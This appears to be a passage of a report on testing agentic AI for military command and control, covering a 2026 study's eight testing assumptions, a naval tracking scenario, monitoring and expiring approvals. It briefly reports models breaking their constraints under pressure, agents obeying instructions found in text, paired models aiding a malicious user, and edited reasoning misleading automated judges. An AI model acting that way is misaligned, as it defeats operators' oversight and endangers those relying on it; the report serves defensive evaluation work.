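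*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from 2026 in which many leading models broke their constraints under pressure to achieve a result, even though nobody was attacking them. Safety did not reliably improve from one generation to the next, so the armed forces cannot assume that a new version will pass a test because the previous one did.

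An Army official discussing Project Griffin warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*).

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

In a study published in August 2026 through Arcadia Impact's AI governance programme, Richard and colleagues asked whether the established ways of testing military systems would work for agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that agents weaken all of them.

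| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so testers can sample each class | An agent makes up its own sequence of actions, and similar tasks can lead to very different sequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs | An agent chooses what to read while it works, and may treat text it finds as an instruction |
| The connected tools and systems are known before use | Users can add tools, databases or further agents after approval |
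| Repeated trials are comparable | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | An agent's memory changes its behaviour even if its software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities, and a sensible change can look just like a misunderstanding |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text, and plans that are sound separately may conflict when combined |
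| A human operator can supervise the system | Agents are hard to understand and work quickly, so approval can become a habit |

There is some experimental evidence against the seventh assumption. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with two models, each of which went along with a malicious user less than 3% of the time. When the user combined them, the pair produced unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it is a good reason to attack a team of agents as a whole when testing it.

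For most of the list, though, Richard and colleagues argue from how agents work, and they ran no tests. They note that secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and that working testers know things that official documents leave out. Their study therefore shows gaps in the published methods but does not establish that any particular system is unsafe.

### The fishing boat that nobody saw

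In one of the study's five command scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of the sea around a group of warships, using data from the ships' radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports. When something is unclear, the agent itself chooses which source to consult. It also stores its findings, so an officer coming on watch gets an up-to-date map.

Suppose at 02:00 the radar picks up a small, slow contact to the north. The agent detected fishing boats there the night before, so it labels the contact a fishing boat and does not request an aircraft to check. At 04:00 a new officer takes over and sees it marked on the map as a fishing boat. At 05:00 a second contact appears nearby, and the agent gives it the same label, partly because of the first. Richard and colleagues warn that such an agent would hand over its guesses and observations without marking which is which.

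Tests before the voyage could easily have missed this. If the testers started every trial with an empty memory, the agent had no earlier boats to reason from. If they gave it a memory, they could have tried only a few of the many histories a long voyage might produce.

The agent's freedom to choose its sources also makes the results hard to explain. Testers might switch off the aircraft's data to see how much worse the map gets without it, but the agent might then consult more allied reports. If the map stays accurate, the testers won't know whether the aircraft were unnecessary or the allies happened to have good information that day. They would need to repeat the trial many times and record every source the agent used.

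By the second week at sea, the agent's accumulated memory has made it behave differently from the version the testers approved. Nobody has installed an update, so the Navy's records still list the system as unchanged, and no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory after every watch would make the original test results more relevant, but it would also remove the continuity the Navy wanted the agent for.

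### Claims that tests can still support

No test can prove that this agent will always keep an accurate map. Richard and colleagues argue that testers should make narrower claims and state what remains uncertain, though they add that some of the methods need more development.

They would first limit the agent's role and the conditions in which it may work. The Navy might approve it to track surface ships with a listed set of sensors, but not to identify submarines or assign weapons. Makers of self-driving cars similarly limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. Unlike bad weather, however, an enemy would study the agent for weaknesses and might deliberately create conditions that the approval does not cover.

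The second claim is that testers should examine how the agent reached its answer, including which sources it consulted and whether it treated its own inference as an observation. If the contact at 02:00 really was a fishing boat, a test that checked only the final map would give the agent full marks even if it had guessed. Another model can help testers review thousands of records, but that model needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate of such automated judges by up to 90%.

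Ordinary software can enforce some rules. For example, before the agent removes a contact from the map, a separate program could check that two sensors support the change or that an officer has approved it. Testers can examine such a rule much more thoroughly than they can examine the agent. This approach works for precise conditions, but nobody can write a complete rule for "keep the commander properly informed".

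Testers can also run the same task many times from the same starting memory to measure how much the agent's results vary. Without this baseline, they cannot tell whether a later difference comes from a real change or from chance.

The last claim is that people can correct the agent in time. If an aircraft finds that the first contact is a warship, someone has to change the label and every conclusion that the agent drew from it, including the label on the second contact. A test could plant a false report, correct it an hour later and measure how long the error persists. Richard and colleagues found that correcting such errors is often difficult in current designs once information has spread between several agents.

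### Testing after every update

A new model, tool or set of instructions can change an agent's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend, so the agent needs to be retested after each change, with enough trials to detect a difference. Suppose the agent mislabelled the contact in 6 of 100 trials before an update and in 12 of 100 afterwards. Even if the update had no effect, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of a difference at least that large. If the same error rates came from 400 trials before and 400 after, that chance would be only about three in 1,000.

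These tests should include the old attacks, variations on them and new attacks by people who know the latest defences. Testers should repeat all the tests when someone adds another agent to the team, even if that agent has passed its own tests.

### Approvals that expire

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without an update, so testing only after updates can miss changes. Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should expire under defined conditions and that the remaining uncertainty should have a named owner. An approval for the ships' agent might end after 90 days, or sooner if someone connects a new source or the agent's behaviour moves outside the measured range. The 90-day limit protects against changes that monitoring fails to detect.

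Monitoring the agent in service provides evidence for renewing or ending its approval. One method is to keep a copy of the agent as the testers approved it, including its starting memory. The operator periodically gives this copy a sample of the real inputs and compares its answers with those of the agent deployed at sea. Staff can then examine the decisions on which the two differ, which may reflect a fault or something useful that the deployed agent has learned.

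Another method uses software that learns the agent's normal pattern of actions and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It can detect sudden changes quickly, but it may miss a slow decline if it keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour. The unchanged copy provides a fixed point of comparison.

Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a new test or a withdrawal, which Richard and colleagues count among the main unresolved problems. If the threshold is too low, officers will get constant alarms and start ignoring them. If it is too high, the agent may mislead officers over several watches before anyone acts. The armed forces could start with a low threshold in exercises and adjust it as they learn which alarms mattered.

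Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the agent. The developer has a commercial reason to keep it running, and a headquarters that depends on it may be reluctant to give it up. For Maven, this would presumably fall to the research and engineering directorate, which Feinberg's memo put in charge of accepting the system's risks. Whoever holds that authority needs direct access to the monitoring results and the power to restrict the agent to safer tasks or switch it off. Withdrawal is realistic only if the staff can still do the work without the agent, so they also have to practise working without it.

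### The objection that this is too slow for war

A commander might object that an enemy won't wait for the test results. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and even that could be slow in battle. If an enemy is already exploiting a flaw, a day spent testing the repair leaves the system exposed for another day. An approval that expired during an offensive could also take away a tool that hundreds of officers depend on, and an imperfect tool is usually better than none.

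Much of the testing can be fast, however, if the armed forces prepare it in advance. If one trial takes ten minutes, 400 trials would take almost three days on one copy of the agent, but 50 minutes on 80 copies. They could also agree beforehand on small changes that need only a short check, as American regulators do for some medical devices. They could then approve a new map symbol the same day, but a new model would still need the full set of tests.

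Better test sites might speed up the introduction of AI. Cashman, Milner and colleagues argue in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) that a shortage of flexible places to test AI has slowed its adoption by the Pentagon. Their team, from the Air Force and MIT, put a prototype AI network sensor into a two-week National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants and about 1,500 simulated computers. Network faults repeatedly cut off the sensor's data, which gave the developers a more realistic idea of how it would perform in service. Nobody attacked the sensor itself, so the trial is evidence that such exercises are practical, but not that the sensor is secure. Cashman and colleagues also suggest that organisations could share test results to avoid each starting again.

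The agent could keep working after its approval expires, either by going back to its last approved version or by continuing in a smaller role in which an officer checks every label. A commander who needs the full version could extend the approval for a day, provided the system records the decision and notifies the responsible authority. Like the emergency override for an isolated unit, this extension carries the risk that people will start to use it routinely.

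Extra computers cannot speed up every part of the work. Inventing new attacks still takes skilled people, whom the Pentagon's red teams already lack. Richard and colleagues left the eighth assumption, that an officer can supervise the agent, for later research because testing it requires experiments with human operators. Testers would have to put tired officers in front of a busy screen, plant errors and count how many the officers catch. Such experiments take weeks to organise, so the armed forces need to run them before a war starts.
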